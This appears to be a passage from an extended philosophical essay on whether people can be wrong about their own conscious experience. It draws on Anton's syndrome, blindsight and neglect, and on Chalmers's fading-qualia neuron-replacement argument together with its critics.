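Caporuscio distinguishes two kinds of introspective judgement. "I am feeling *this*" is hard to get wrong, because "this" refers to whatever one is feeling. "I am feeling anxious" requires choosing a concept, and one can choose the wrong one, for example by mistaking hunger for anxiety. If H. S. was vividly imagining scissors and took this for seeing them, she may have chosen the wrong concept in the same way.

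Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, draws a related distinction between two ways of thinking about an experience. You can think of it as the kind that red things typically cause in you, or you can think of it directly, in terms of what it is like. When H. S. said that her sensations were visual, she may have meant that they were the kind of state she used to be in when she looked at things. She could be wrong about that and still know what her present state was like.

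Shoemaker's argument concerns a more basic error, in which there is no experience to misclassify. Even if H. S. made that error, she may not have made it by introspecting as healthy people do. A sighted person who says "I can see it, but only vaguely" can look again, compare it with something clearer and change their mind. H. S. could not check her claims this way, and her descriptions followed whatever the doctor suggested. If her claims did not come from the process that normally produces such judgements, they are weak evidence about how reliable that process is when it works.

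### From one mistake to every experience

Even if H. S. did judge falsely that she was having a visual experience, it would not follow that all of a person's judgements about their experience could be false at once. She could still hear her doctor, and was presumably right that she could. She had also been able to see before her strokes. Macpherson notes that there are no reports of Anton's syndrome in people born blind. This is what we should expect if patients are keeping a belief that used to be true, using a concept of seeing that they acquired by seeing. A lifelong zombie would never have had any experience from which to acquire the belief or the concept.

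Other people may also make this kind of error, including some healthy people. Some blind people can sense objects at a distance and describe what seems to be a feeling on the face. Eric Schwitzgebel and Michael Gordon argue that they are really hearing echoes, and that sighted people often make the same mistake about their own experience. Allen-Hermanson rejects their argument. Michel and colleagues suggest that consciousness may have frequent gaps that nobody notices, so that it seems more continuous than it is. If these proposals are right, errors about experience are much more common than most people suppose, although the people who make them still have many experiences.

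Shoemaker could accept every one of these errors. He objected to ersatz states because they would make the felt quality of an experience irrelevant to what we know about our own minds. H. S.'s loss of sight, by contrast, made a large difference. She could not tell a comb from an exercise book, and her doctors discovered the problem by asking her simple questions. One can consistently hold that introspection sometimes breaks down in a damaged brain and that it could not be wrong about everything in a system that works exactly like a healthy one. Anton's syndrome therefore undermines the second premise only if that premise assumes that *any* false judgement of this kind would destroy our knowledge.

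### What an illusionist would make of it

Illusionists think that everyone makes this error. They hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, though introspection makes it seem to. The philosopher Keith Frankish says that we instead have "quasi-phenomenal" properties, which are ordinary physical or functional properties that introspection misrepresents as felt qualities.

An illusionist could use Anton's syndrome to show that the brain can firmly convince someone that they are having an experience when they are not. If this can happen to H. S., being equally convinced does not prove that the rest of us are right.

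Macpherson says that H. S. lacks the visual experience that sighted people have, but an illusionist has to say that sighted people lack it too, at least in the sense that philosophers intend. On this view, sighted people have a working visual state that introspection misdescribes, much as a stick in water looks bent. H. S. has lost most of that state, so her conviction is more like seeing a stick when there is none. Her case shows that this second kind of error is possible, but illusionism requires the first kind, in which people misdescribe a state they do have.

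Many realists, who believe that phenomenal consciousness exists, think illusionism is incoherent. We can distinguish how ordinary objects appear from how they are, but *On Leaving Out What It's Like* states the view that this distinction does not apply to conscious states. On this view, if you seem to be in pain, you are in pain. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, calls this thesis "No-Gap" and argues that illusionists can reject it, which makes them harder to refute than most realists suppose.

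A realist can reconcile the case of H. S. with No-Gap on either interpretation. If she had imagery, something appeared to her visually, so she had an experience. If she was only confabulating, she believed that she was having a visual experience, but nothing appeared to her. No-Gap is about appearances, so a false belief without an appearance does not contradict it.

An illusionist can reply that there is no such difference, because for something to seem to have a felt quality is just for a person to be disposed to judge that it does. If so, it did seem to H. S. that she had visual experience, and No-Gap is false. The two sides can therefore agree on everything she said and did, and on the state of her brain, but disagree about whether her case refutes No-Gap.

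Realists may add that healthy people have better grounds for their conviction than H. S. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* appeals to acquaintance, a direct awareness of one's own experience, to explain how beliefs about an experience can be justified even if the experience does not help cause them. This is close to Macpherson's good case and has the same limitation. It explains how we could know that we have experiences if we have them, but an illusionist denies that we do.

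If illusionism is true, the question becomes whether functional organisation fixes the illusion of conscious experience. It would, because a system with the same functional organisation as a sighted person would introspect in the same way and so be under the same illusion. Its organisation would then fix everything there is to fix, including the conviction that a functional account leaves something out.

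## Does anosognosia defeat the argument from gradual neuron replacement?

Chalmers's best-known argument for organisational invariance assumes that a rational, conscious being could not be utterly wrong about its own experience. If H. S. was confabulating, as Macpherson thinks, she may have been wrong in this way. But her case threatens the argument only if she is enough like Joe, the imaginary man in the argument whose brain is part neurons and part silicon.

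### From neurons to chips

Chalmers begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show. Suppose that the laws of nature allow a functional isomorph of him that has no experience at all. He calls it Robot, and supposes that it lacks experience because its brain consists of silicon chips. He then imagines a series of brains leading from his own to Robot's:

1. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny devices turn the electrical and chemical signals that arrive into digital ones, the chip works out how the neuron would have responded, and other devices turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals.
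2. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. These chips can send each other digital signals directly.
3. Later brains contain larger and larger patches of silicon, with chemical signals only at the edges of each patch.
4. In the last, chips have replaced all the neurons. This brain is a copy of Robot's.

Each chip affects its neighbours exactly as the neuron it replaced would have. All the brains therefore have the same organisation, and their owners would say and do the same things in the same situation.

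Many people doubt that a chip could do this. Schwitzgebel, in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), gives the example of nitric oxide, which diffuses through the brain and affects how neurons work. Probably nothing could copy such processes without copying the chemistry. Chalmers replies that there would then be no silicon isomorphs for his principle to apply to. This is correct, but if only living neurons could have the organisation of a brain, the principle would be true mainly because it applied to so little.

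### Joe at the basketball game

Suppose Chalmers is watching basketball. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. Robot, in the same seat, experiences nothing. Experience must disappear somewhere in the series between them, either suddenly or gradually.

If experience disappears suddenly, replacing one particular neuron must make the difference. Switching between that neuron and its chip could then turn a whole field of vivid experience on and off. Chalmers thinks any such point would be arbitrary and would require a jump in the basic laws of nature unlike any we know of. He points out that even physical systems in which a tiny change has enormous effects pass through the stages in between. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block agrees that sudden loss is implausible, because the brain works through circuits of many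 neurons and he knows of no accepted model in which destroying a single neuron has massive effects.

If experience instead disappears gradually, someone in the middle of the series, Joe, must have faded experiences. He sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears a distant rumble instead of a roar, and feels only the mildest twinge of a headache. But because he has the same organisation as Chalmers, he exclaims about the bright red uniforms and complains about the noise. He also *judges* that his experiences are vivid, at least if a judgement is a state with a certain functional role. So Joe is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way to find out.

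Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely. When experience fades in ordinary life, the person's functioning changes too. People falling asleep, for example, don't insist they are wide awake. In every familiar case, conscious beings can judge their experiences fairly accurately as long as they are rational and not distracted, and Joe is both. It is much more reasonable to suppose that Joe sees the same bright red as Chalmers. If experience neither fades nor suddenly disappears anywhere in the series, Robot must have it too.

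Chalmers accepts that there could be a continuum between full experience and none, but he objects to what the people in the middle of it would have to be like. His argument may sound like the ancient puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap, but it differs because that puzzle depends on ignoring the vague cases in the middle.

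Searle imagined a more frightening middle stage of the replacement, in which the person realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. In this version, Joe would be right about his experience but unable to tell anyone. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in Joe's brain for these extra thoughts to occur. His remaining neurons do exactly what they would do in someone thinking "Nice basketball game", and Searle surely does not mean that the chips are having the thoughts. This is a good answer unless thoughts can change without any change in how the brain functions, as a very strong kind of dualist might believe.

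Chalmers presents the argument as showing that its conclusion is plausible, not as proving it. The argument could establish only that functional organisation fixes experience by natural law, because it starts from his having experiences, which is a fact about our world that he cannot derive by reasoning alone.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. Chalmers uses a second thought experiment, dancing qualia, to rule this out. Suppose a person and a silicon isomorph look at the same apple, and one experiences red while the other experiences blue. The series of brains between them must include two that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. Now suppose a silicon copy of the part that differs is installed in the first person's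 head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip of the switch would change how the apple looked, but the person would notice nothing, however closely they were paying attention, because their organisation would stay the same. Chalmers adds that if this were possible, it might be happening to all of us now, since the molecules in our brains are always changing. The argument does not rule out, for example, a very slight difference in shade or a change at the unattended edge of vision. Chalmers originally thought it the stronger of the two arguments, but he now prefers the fading version, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

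### Chalmers's answer to blindness denial

Chalmers anticipates the objection that people who deny their blindness are badly wrong about their experience. He answers that these people are not fully rational. When an injury has damaged the way someone forms beliefs, "anything goes", and they might equally believe they are Napoleon. Joe, whose neurons have been partly replaced, is by contrast thoughtful and sensible in conversation, and draws conclusions as well as Chalmers does. Chalmers claims only that a rational being with undamaged faculties could not be so mistaken.

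This fits H. S. reasonably well. Someone thinking clearly would have begun to doubt her eyesight when her doctor suggested there was no exercise book. But the remark about Napoleon makes anosognosia sound much more general than it is. Block notes that patients may deny one deficit while complaining about others. Michel and colleagues think wider cognitive problems contribute to some cases of Anton's syndrome, but perhaps not to all.

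If a patient reasons well about everything except their own sight, Chalmers's answer risks being circular. He cannot call the patient irrational *because* they are wrong about their experience and then use that irrationality to explain the error away. He needs independent evidence of poor reasoning. H. S. provides some, since she kept her belief despite strong evidence against it, although that evidence concerned only the belief in question.

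### Patients who seem rational

Half-field blindness is a harder case for Chalmers. The study that found 62% of patients unaware of it within a day of the stroke excluded people with psychiatric disorders such as schizophrenia and dementia, but the remaining patients may still not have reasoned normally so soon after a stroke. This worry hardly applies to glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve and not the parts of the brain used for reasoning. One person with glaucoma said, "If I had symptoms, I might be worried", which is perfectly logical.

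People who seem rational can lose a good deal of visual experience without noticing. Chalmers can still reply that they have only failed to notice an absence, which need not involve a false belief. By contrast, Joe, whose neurons are gradually replaced in Chalmers's thought experiment, looks straight at a uniform, attends to its colour and judges that he is experiencing bright red when he is experiencing pale pink.

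Michel and colleagues compare glaucoma to experiments in which people miss a large change in a picture because it happens slowly. Joe's error doesn't depend on slow change, even though his neurons are replaced one at a time. Chalmers's series is a range of possible brains, and nobody has to pass through them over time. A surgeon could install all of Joe's chips in one night, and Joe would still be wrong about the colour he was experiencing, not just about whether it had changed.

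Doctors can also usually correct the mistaken belief of patients with half-field blindness that their sight is normal, because a test reveals the ability they have lost. No test could correct Joe in this way, because his chips distinguish wavelengths of light as well as his neurons did, so he would pass any test of colour vision.

| | Has function changed? | Is reasoning intact? | What would correct the error? | Kind of error |
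|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | No | Yes, judging by how he functions | Nothing | Believes that faint experiences are vivid |
| H. S. | Yes, she is blind | Doubtful, at least about her sight | Time, in most people with the syndrome; her doctors' questions did not | Believes that she sees; also wrong about having visual experience if she is confabulating |
| Patient unaware of half-field blindness | Yes, half the visual field is gone | Apparently, in many cases | Usually a map of the visual field | Fails to notice what is missing |
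| Person with unnoticed glaucoma | Yes, slowly and from the edges | Yes | An eye examination | Fails to notice a gradual loss |

Anosognosia does not refute Chalmers's premise. A counterexample would have to be someone who reasons soundly but is massively mistaken about their present experience. The patients who reason well make a milder mistake, and H. S., who may have been massively mistaken, did not reason well about her sight.

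Anosognosia weakens the argument from gradual neuron replacement. Michel and colleagues conclude that patients often learn of their deficits by finding out what they can and cannot do, for example by failing a test they expected to pass, rather than through introspection alone. Joe's chips send exactly the signals that his neurons would have sent, so nothing would conflict with what his brain expected and he would notice nothing. Unlike every real patient, Joe has lost no function, but this also explains why he would be wrong about his experience if it had faded.

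Another problem with Chalmers's appeal to familiar cases is that everyone whose introspection we have studied has had a brain made of neurons. Someone who thinks that experience requires neurons would also expect these people to be mostly right about their experiences, so the fact that they are does not favour Chalmers's view. He can still say that it is simpler to suppose that judgement and experience go together in the same way in every rational mind, whatever it is made of, which gives his view modest support.

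### Is Joe's introspection healthy?

Chalmers says that Joe suffers from "no functional pathology". Block thinks this phrase hides the main issue. One normal function of an experience of pink is to lead people to judge that they are experiencing pink. Joe's experience of pink leads him to judge that he is experiencing bright red, so in one ordinary sense his introspection isn't working. He is free of pathology only in a narrower sense that counts the causal relations among the parts of his brain and ignores what he experiences. Block objects that Chalmers cannot assume this narrower sense in an argument *for* a kind of functionalism, though a functionalist may find it natural.

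Chalmers could avoid the phrase by listing things that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and pointing out that none of them affects Joe. Block asks why a half-silicon brain should not be on the list. We would find out what belongs on it by studying how experiences give rise to judgements, and he doubts that anyone can do this by reflection alone.

Block uses anosognosia for paralysis as an example of an error that nobody would have predicted from everyday life. Some patients, when told to raise a paralysed arm, say that they are moving it even though they can see that it is still. They may be experiencing a motionless arm while claiming that it is moving. Block admits that in the videos he has seen, nobody asked the patients whether they were having an *experience* of moving the arm. He also accepts that they are irrational in some respects, since they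 try to walk on a paralysed leg and fall over. The example therefore has much the same weakness as Anton's syndrome. But Block argues that such an error need not always come with bad reasoning, because the processes that connect experience to judgement may differ from those people use to think and decide.

Block's other illustration uses a theory rather than patients. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Block does not take the theory very seriously, but he doubts that Joe's case refutes it. Joe has fewer microtubules than Chalmers, so someone who held the theory would expect him to have less experience and would know in advance that he would deny it.

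Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable but suspects that Chalmers's argument could survive it, since something about Joe is obviously bizarre. That may be right, but people who already think experience depends on biology will not find it bizarre that judgement no longer matches experience after someone replaces half of a brain's biology.

### Why trust Joe and not Robot?

Schwitzgebel develops a similar objection in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). He says that the argument should persuade someone who does not know whether Robot has experiences. If asked, Robot would say that it was having vivid red experiences, but this person would not accept the answer as evidence, because if they did, they would not need the argument.

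Joe says the same thing as Robot because his brain has the same organisation. To be persuaded, the doubter must assume that someone in Joe's position would be right about his experience, but not assume the same about Robot. Some brains in the series differ from Robot's by a single neuron, so it would be strange to trust everyone in the series except Robot. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to extend our trust in ordinary people along the series towards Robot rather than extend our distrust of Robot back towards Joe.

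Chalmers offers one reason to treat Joe and Robot differently. He grants that Robot could be completely wrong, because if it is "all dark inside" there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong, whereas Joe is conscious. But this difference matters only if being conscious makes a person's judgements about their experience more accurate. The process that produces those judgements has the same organisation and gives the same results in Joe and Robot.

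Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe's mistake could come about. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that uses signals from the visual areas to detect an experience of red. In Joe, chips have replaced the visual areas and send the same signals the neurons would have sent, so the module reports an experience of red whether or not there is one. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light green. Even with excellent eyes, you will think the tree is green.

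He calls this a cartoon of how introspection works, and a more realistic account might be much messier. Someone who thinks, as Macpherson does, that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience itself would reject the module altogether. But then the doubter can ask whether Joe is introspecting or only producing the same words by some other process, as H. S. may have done. Neither view gives the doubter a reason to be confident about Joe.

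The same objection applies to the dancing qualia version, because the backup circuit sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the part it replaces. Schwitzgebel still accepts Chalmers's conclusion, or one very like it. He thinks there are probably many species of intelligent aliens with very different bodies, and that it would be suspiciously lucky if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness.

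### What if Joe's experience is neither present nor absent?

Chalmers assumes that if experience doesn't vanish suddenly, someone partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, must have a faint version of it. Mogensen rejects this assumption, so he does not need Joe, or anyone with anosognosia, to be wrong about having a faint experience.

He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, roughly as water is a particular chemical substance. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it has certainly not become a faint bronze, or a bronze of Plato. Similarly, there may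 be no fact about whether Joe has Chalmers's vivid experience of the game, but he certainly doesn't have a different experience of it.

We can make this precise by treating a vague word as having many acceptable exact definitions. A statement is true if it is true on every definition, false if it is false on every definition, and otherwise neither. Suppose, for illustration, that the acceptable definitions of "brain" set the maximum proportion of chips at values spread evenly from 30% to 70%.

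| Neurons replaced | Definitions on which this is still a brain | Does the person have the vivid experience? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | Yes |
| 40% | Three-quarters | Indeterminate |
| 50% | Half | Indeterminate |
| 80% | None | No |

It is now not true of any particular neuron that replacing it ends the experience, because different definitions put the end at different neurons. Nor does anyone definitely have faded experiences and definitely misjudge them. Joe may wrongly say that he is definitely conscious. But Chalmers's evidence concerns people who are clearly conscious, and Mogensen observes that there are no uncontroversial borderline cases to show what a borderline conscious person could tell about their own experience.

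Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, the experience would disappear when one particular neuron was replaced. Mogensen doesn't find this as absurd as Chalmers does. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright. When the writing becomes too faint to be a sentence, the description disappears all at once. An experience might likewise keep representing bright red uniforms until whatever carries it has worn away. Until then, Joe would be right to say that they looked bright red.

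### Replacing the visual neurons first

A surgeon could instead begin by replacing only the neurons that handle vision. One might then expect Joe to lose all visual experience but still experience sound, smell and pain, and to keep insisting that he can see the game. This Joe is much more like H. S. than the Joe with the pale pink uniforms is. Mogensen remarks that people with Anton's syndrome have something like this combination, so Chalmers has to explain why it would be so much harder to accept in Joe. Chalmers again answers that Joe is rational.

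Mogensen himself replies that Joe would not lose visual experience separately from the rest of his experience. He appeals to holism, the view that each part of a person's experience at a given time is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. If the whole is a single pattern of activity across the brain, replacing the visual neurons makes it less clear that the *entire* pattern is brain activity, rather than removing one part and leaving the rest. People who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex still hear and feel pain, because their remaining neurons form a complete pattern that contains no visual information. Joe's case differs because the chips still contribute visual information to the pattern.

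Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats. Some of the best reasons for rejecting it would not help him, because they come from theories such as Victor Lamme's, on which activity within the visual areas can produce an experience by itself. A person might never be able to report such an experience, so people with healthy brains could be wrong about what they experience.

The main difficulty with the reply is that it requires borderline cases of experience, and many philosophers, including Chalmers, think there cannot be any. It is hard to imagine being Joe if there is no fact about whether he is having a vivid experience or none. Mogensen answers that what counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so assuming that consciousness has no borderline cases nearly rules out biological theories before the argument begins. He claims only that the fading argument does not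 refute such a theory, not that he has shown the theory to be true.

### A theory that accepts the fading

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to the way a system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole. On this theory, an ordinary computer could simulate a brain perfectly and have almost no experience, because its physical structure is so different. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) applies Chalmers's thought experiment to this claim. Neurons are gradually replaced by a computer simulation of them and the connections between them, while tiny robots in the brain pass signals between the computer and the remaining neurons. The paper concludes that Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch are committed to saying that experience would gradually fade.

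The theory thus accepts the consequence that Chalmers finds absurd. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) treats this separation of experience from cognition as a serious problem for the theory, but it is a problem only for someone who already trusts Chalmers's premise about introspection. Carrying out the replacement would not settle the matter, even if the volunteer believed the theory and expected her experience to fade. She would report that her experience remained whether or not it had faded.

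## Can experience be present when the person denies it?

People with blindsight might be wrongly denying an experience, the opposite of wrongly claiming one. If so, they do experience the things they guess correctly, and most philosophers have misdescribed their condition.

Patients could wrongly deny an experience in two ways. Phillips thinks they have faint experiences that they could report but are too cautious to mention. A more radical possibility is that an experience never reaches the brain systems people use for reasoning and speech. The patient would then deny it sincerely, however the experimenter phrased the question. Block thinks such experiences may exist and that some people with brain injuries may have them.

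### Inverse Anton's syndrome

In inverse Anton's syndrome, people who apparently can see insist that they can't. The condition is very rare, and philosophers have mostly discussed one man, whom Hartmann and colleagues described in 1991.

He said that he had no visual sensations. Yet when things appeared in the upper right part of his visual field, he could name objects and colours, read single words, and recognise famous faces and the emotions on them. Kauffmann reports that his accuracy was above 50%, far higher than he could have achieved by guessing at a word or a famous face. Unlike DB, he didn't need a list of options. When the doctors asked how he did it, he said things like "I feel it" and "it clicks".

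Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, adds that the man did no better than chance at telling whether a room was lit or dark. He had no obvious reason to lie or to deceive himself. A small island of his primary visual cortex had survived, but both of his parietal lobes, which help to direct attention, were damaged.

Doctors have since reported a few other cases. Brázdil, Kuba and Křížová describe a woman of 70 who denied that she could see in *Inverzní Antonův syndrom* (2000). *Inverse Anton syndrome* (2019) describes a man of 66 who insisted that he had gone blind after a stroke on the left side of his brain. His right eye scored 6/12, meaning he could make out at 6 metres what a person with normal sight can make out at 12, and his left eye scored 6/48. He never asked for help with his blindness. The stroke had also impaired his speech, so it is hard to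 know exactly what he was denying.

### Access without experience, or experience without knowing it?

Block suggested that Hartmann's patient might have visual access without visual experience. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that visual experience requires attention as well as activity in the ventral stream, the brain pathway that people use to recognise things. Damage to the parietal lobes might block that attention. The patient would then be a limited but real version of Block's superblindsighter.

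Kauffmann agrees that the man is closer to being a partial zombie than anyone with blindsight, but denies that the man has access without experience. This argument depends partly on Kauffmann's definition of access as reflective awareness of an experience. The man was aware of the thoughts that "clicked" but not of the visual state that caused them, so by this definition he had no access to that state. As with superblindsight, this doesn't establish what he experienced.

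Kauffmann also suggests that the man may have had visual experiences after all. He named colours accurately but said he could "feel" or "hear" them. When shown orange, he said "like sky" and then "like sunset", and for green he said "I feel something clear". Kauffmann thinks these remarks may describe an experience that was "overtly reported but only covertly experienced".

The remarks are weak evidence for this. Someone who merely knew that a card was orange might also think of a sunset, and a feeling that accompanies a colour need not be visual. Kauffmann also admits that the man's injuries don't quite fit. If an experience had been cut off from the systems that use it, one might expect damage to the frontal lobes, but scans showed them largely intact. Hartmann and colleagues thought that the injury had instead disconnected the parietal attention systems from visual processing. Kauffmann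 replies that the man might still have had experiences he couldn't attend to.

Even if Kauffmann is right, this is not a clear case of experience without access in Block's sense, because the man could say which word was in front of him. He would have had the experience and much of the access, and lacked only the knowledge that he was seeing.

### Experience that outruns access

Block's best-known evidence that people experience more than they can access comes from healthy volunteers. In 1960 George Sperling showed people a grid of letters and numbers, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They said they could see all or almost all of the characters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the grid disappeared, whose pitch indicated which row to report. They could name all or almost all of the characters in whichever row he chose. Since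 they did not know the row in advance, they must have kept information about the whole grid for a moment.

In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block argues that people experience the specific shape of nearly every character but can hold only about four in working memory, the short-term store they use for reporting and comparing. A rival explanation is that they experience a grid of characters without much detail, while their brains store the details unconsciously until the tone sounds.

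Sperling's volunteers said they saw the whole grid, and Block uses this as part of his evidence that they did. Even if he is right that the experiment shows people can experience more detail than they can report, it doesn't show that someone who reports seeing nothing may be wrong, because the volunteers never denied an experience.

A patient known as G.K. comes closer to being a case of experience that the person denies. He has visual extinction, so he can identify a single object on either side, but when there is one on each side, he says he sees only the one on the right. Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned his brain while he looked at faces, focusing on the fusiform face area, which becomes active when people experience seeing a face. (If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people see them alternately, and activity in this area rises when they see the face and falls when they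 see the house, although the pictures stay the same.) When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, the area was almost as active as when he reported one.

In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), Block suggested that such denials might be "in a sense wrong", because the patients might have the experience without knowing it. But as Block later pointed out, at least three explanations predict that G.K. will deny seeing the face:

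- He experiences the face but doesn't know it, because he can't attend to it.
- Activity in the fusiform face area is only part of what makes an experience one of a face, and the rest is missing.
- This activity would make an experience one of a face, but something that every experience needs is missing.

### Two studies of neglect

People with spatial neglect fail to notice or respond to things on one side, although the injury has spared the basic visual and motor areas of the brain. They may leave the food on one half of a plate. The damage is usually in the right parietal lobe, and the neglected side is usually the left. Extinction is a closely related condition.

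In 2012 Block used neglect to argue for *unconscious* seeing, citing two experiments as "dramatic evidence". Phillips examines both in *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016).

Ro and Rafal (1996) asked a patient, SD, to mark the middle of horizontal lines that had arrow-like fins at both ends. Healthy people misjudge the middle when the fins at both ends point the same way. Some of the figures differed only in the fins on the left, the side SD neglected. Her marks shifted with those fins in the same direction as healthy people's do.

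Vuilleumier and Landis (1998) used four black discs, each with a wedge cut out, arranged so that healthy people seem to see a rectangle lying on top of the discs. Their three patients marked the middle of this figure as they would for a real rectangle, not as they would for separate parallel lines. The discs on the left had apparently affected what they saw.

To find out whether the patients were conscious of the left-hand features, both teams asked them whether two figures were the same.

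| Where the figures differed | Vuilleumier and Landis's patients, correct answers | SD, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 of 8 for each | 96% |
| On the right | 8 of 8 for each | All but one |
| On the left | 2 of 8, 1 of 8 and 1 of 8 | None |

The patients seemed unaware of the left side, but it influenced where they put their marks. Block concluded that a single perception can have both conscious and unconscious parts, and therefore that unconscious seeing is the same kind of thing as conscious seeing.

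### Phillips's reply

Phillips argues that comparing two figures requires more attention and memory than marking the middle of one, and that people with neglect often have deficits in both attention and memory. A patient might therefore experience the left side of a figure and still fail the comparison. Phillips also argues that Vuilleumier and Landis's comparison tested the wrong feature, because the illusion depends on the inner edges of the discs. The discs in the comparison differed only in whether they were solid black or striped.

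The criterion problem that affects blindsight may also affect this comparison. Healthy people tend to answer "same" when a difference is hard to see, so a patient with poor vision on the left might do so despite having some experience of the difference. The scores fit this suggestion, since Vuilleumier and Landis's patients said "different" on 4 of the 24 trials with a difference on the left and on none of the 24 trials with identical figures. If those four answers had been scattered at random over the 48 trials, all four would have landed on the left-difference trials only about 5% of the time. The patients may therefore have had some information about the left side, though the numbers are too small to establish it.

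Phillips finds the same weakness in the most famous study of neglect. In 1988 Marshall and Halligan showed a woman called PS drawings of two houses, one with flames coming out of its left side. She said they were the same. When asked which she would rather live in, she called it a silly question, but she chose the house that wasn't on fire on 9 of 11 trials. Choosing a house is effectively a forced choice, so a reluctance to say "different" couldn't have affected her choices.

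Phillips's most important objection is aimed at Block in particular. Block's evidence that the patients did not experience the left-hand features is that they failed to report a difference. But Block also holds that people can have experiences they cannot report, and has suggested that this may be true of people with extinction. By his own standards, a failure to report shows only a lack of access, so he needs another reason to think the experience is missing. He cannot simply point to the brain damage, because he has cited G.K.'s brain damage as a reason to doubt G.K.'s denials.

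Block can accept this objection and still consistently believe both that people sometimes experience more than they can access and that some seeing is unconscious. But he cannot use a patient's failure to report an experience to tell which of the two is happening.

### Block's answer

In *The Anna Karenina Principle and Skepticism about Unconscious Perception* (2016), Block largely gives up neglect as an example. He says he never thought neglect or blindsight was among the best cases of unconscious perception, and that he used neglect because he could present it briefly in a paper with a strict word limit. He also accepts that brain-injured people's reports about their experience are always hard to interpret, since the injury may have affected the processes behind the reports.

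He bases his case on healthy people instead. Moutoussis and Zeki (2002) briefly and repeatedly showed a red face on a green background to one eye and a green face on a red background to the other. The colours fused, and on 95% of these trials people reported seeing a plain yellow field. When they had to guess between a face and a house, they were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet much the same brain areas were active as when people consciously saw a face or a house, though less strongly. In a later version, people bet money on their guesses, and their bets carried no information about which picture they had seen.

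This is a good answer to the worry about cautious reporting, because someone who was merely cautious should still have guessed well. It answers the objection about Block's own view less completely, because if an experience could be cut off from every kind of access, someone might have it and still guess at random. Block grants that nobody can prove a perception is unconscious without a scientific account of what consciousness is.

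The answer is also little help with blindsight. The best reason to think the volunteers did not experience the faces is that they couldn't tell faces from houses. People with blindsight can tell things apart, so anyone who thinks they lack experience needs a different reason.

### A proposal to require both

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), would settle this question by redefining consciousness. They count a state as conscious only if the brain represents its content in a format that *could* feel like something and other systems have access to that content.

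On this proposal, information is conscious only if it has phenomenal content and the person has access to it. A superblindsighter who used visual information without phenomenal content would not be conscious of it. G.K. would also not be conscious of a face on the left if his brain represented it in the right format but he had no access to it. That content could become conscious later if he gained access to it.

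Under the proposal, people can still be conscious of things they fail to report, because reporting also depends on memory and language. Hartmann's patient might therefore have been conscious of the words he read, if their content was in the right format and he was wrong only about how he was reading them. Blindsight is harder to classify. Mudrik and colleagues describe access as allowing "at least a minimal influence" on thought or behaviour, and a correct guess shows some influence. If that is enough, whether the person is conscious of the stimulus depends on whether the information is in the right format, and they leave open what that format is.

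They also take no position on functionalism. The useful functions of consciousness might depend entirely on access. If so, a machine could perform them without any phenomenal content, and it would not be conscious.

In a reply, *In defense of a distinction* (2026), Phillips defends Block's distinction between experience and access, despite having attacked Block's use of neglect. Block's claim that experience can occur without access may be false, but Phillips argues that a definition can't show this. If researchers adopted the new terms, they would soon need another name for states that feel like something to a person who has no access to them, even if no such states exist. This seems right, because calling G.K.'s perception of the face "unconscious" would not tell us whether it felt like anything to him.

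### What would count as evidence?

People's reports are normally a good guide to their experience, but as Phillips notes, so is their ability to tell things apart. In blindsight, people deny seeing things they can tell apart, and we cannot use the denial to decide which guide to trust.

Researchers can fairly easily show that someone has an experience they have not reported. P4, for example, mentioned the sensations in his blind field only when researchers interviewed him. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006) told a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis. An area of her brain involved in planning movement became active, as it does in healthy people, and stayed active for 30 seconds until they asked her to stop. Block regards this activity as a fallible sign of consciousness. But P4 could describe his sensations and the woman could follow an instruction, so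 these cases are not evidence of experience without access.

A patient who recovered might say, "I was seeing all along." This would be worth knowing, but the memory could be false. Block recognises the same problem in his everyday example of suddenly noticing a jackhammer and feeling that you have been hearing it for some time.

Evidence from the brain faces what Block calls a methodological puzzle. Researchers look for the neural basis of experience in people whose reports they trust, but those people's brains also contain the activity that makes the reports possible. To decide whether that activity is part of the experience, researchers seem to need to know already whether experience can occur without it.

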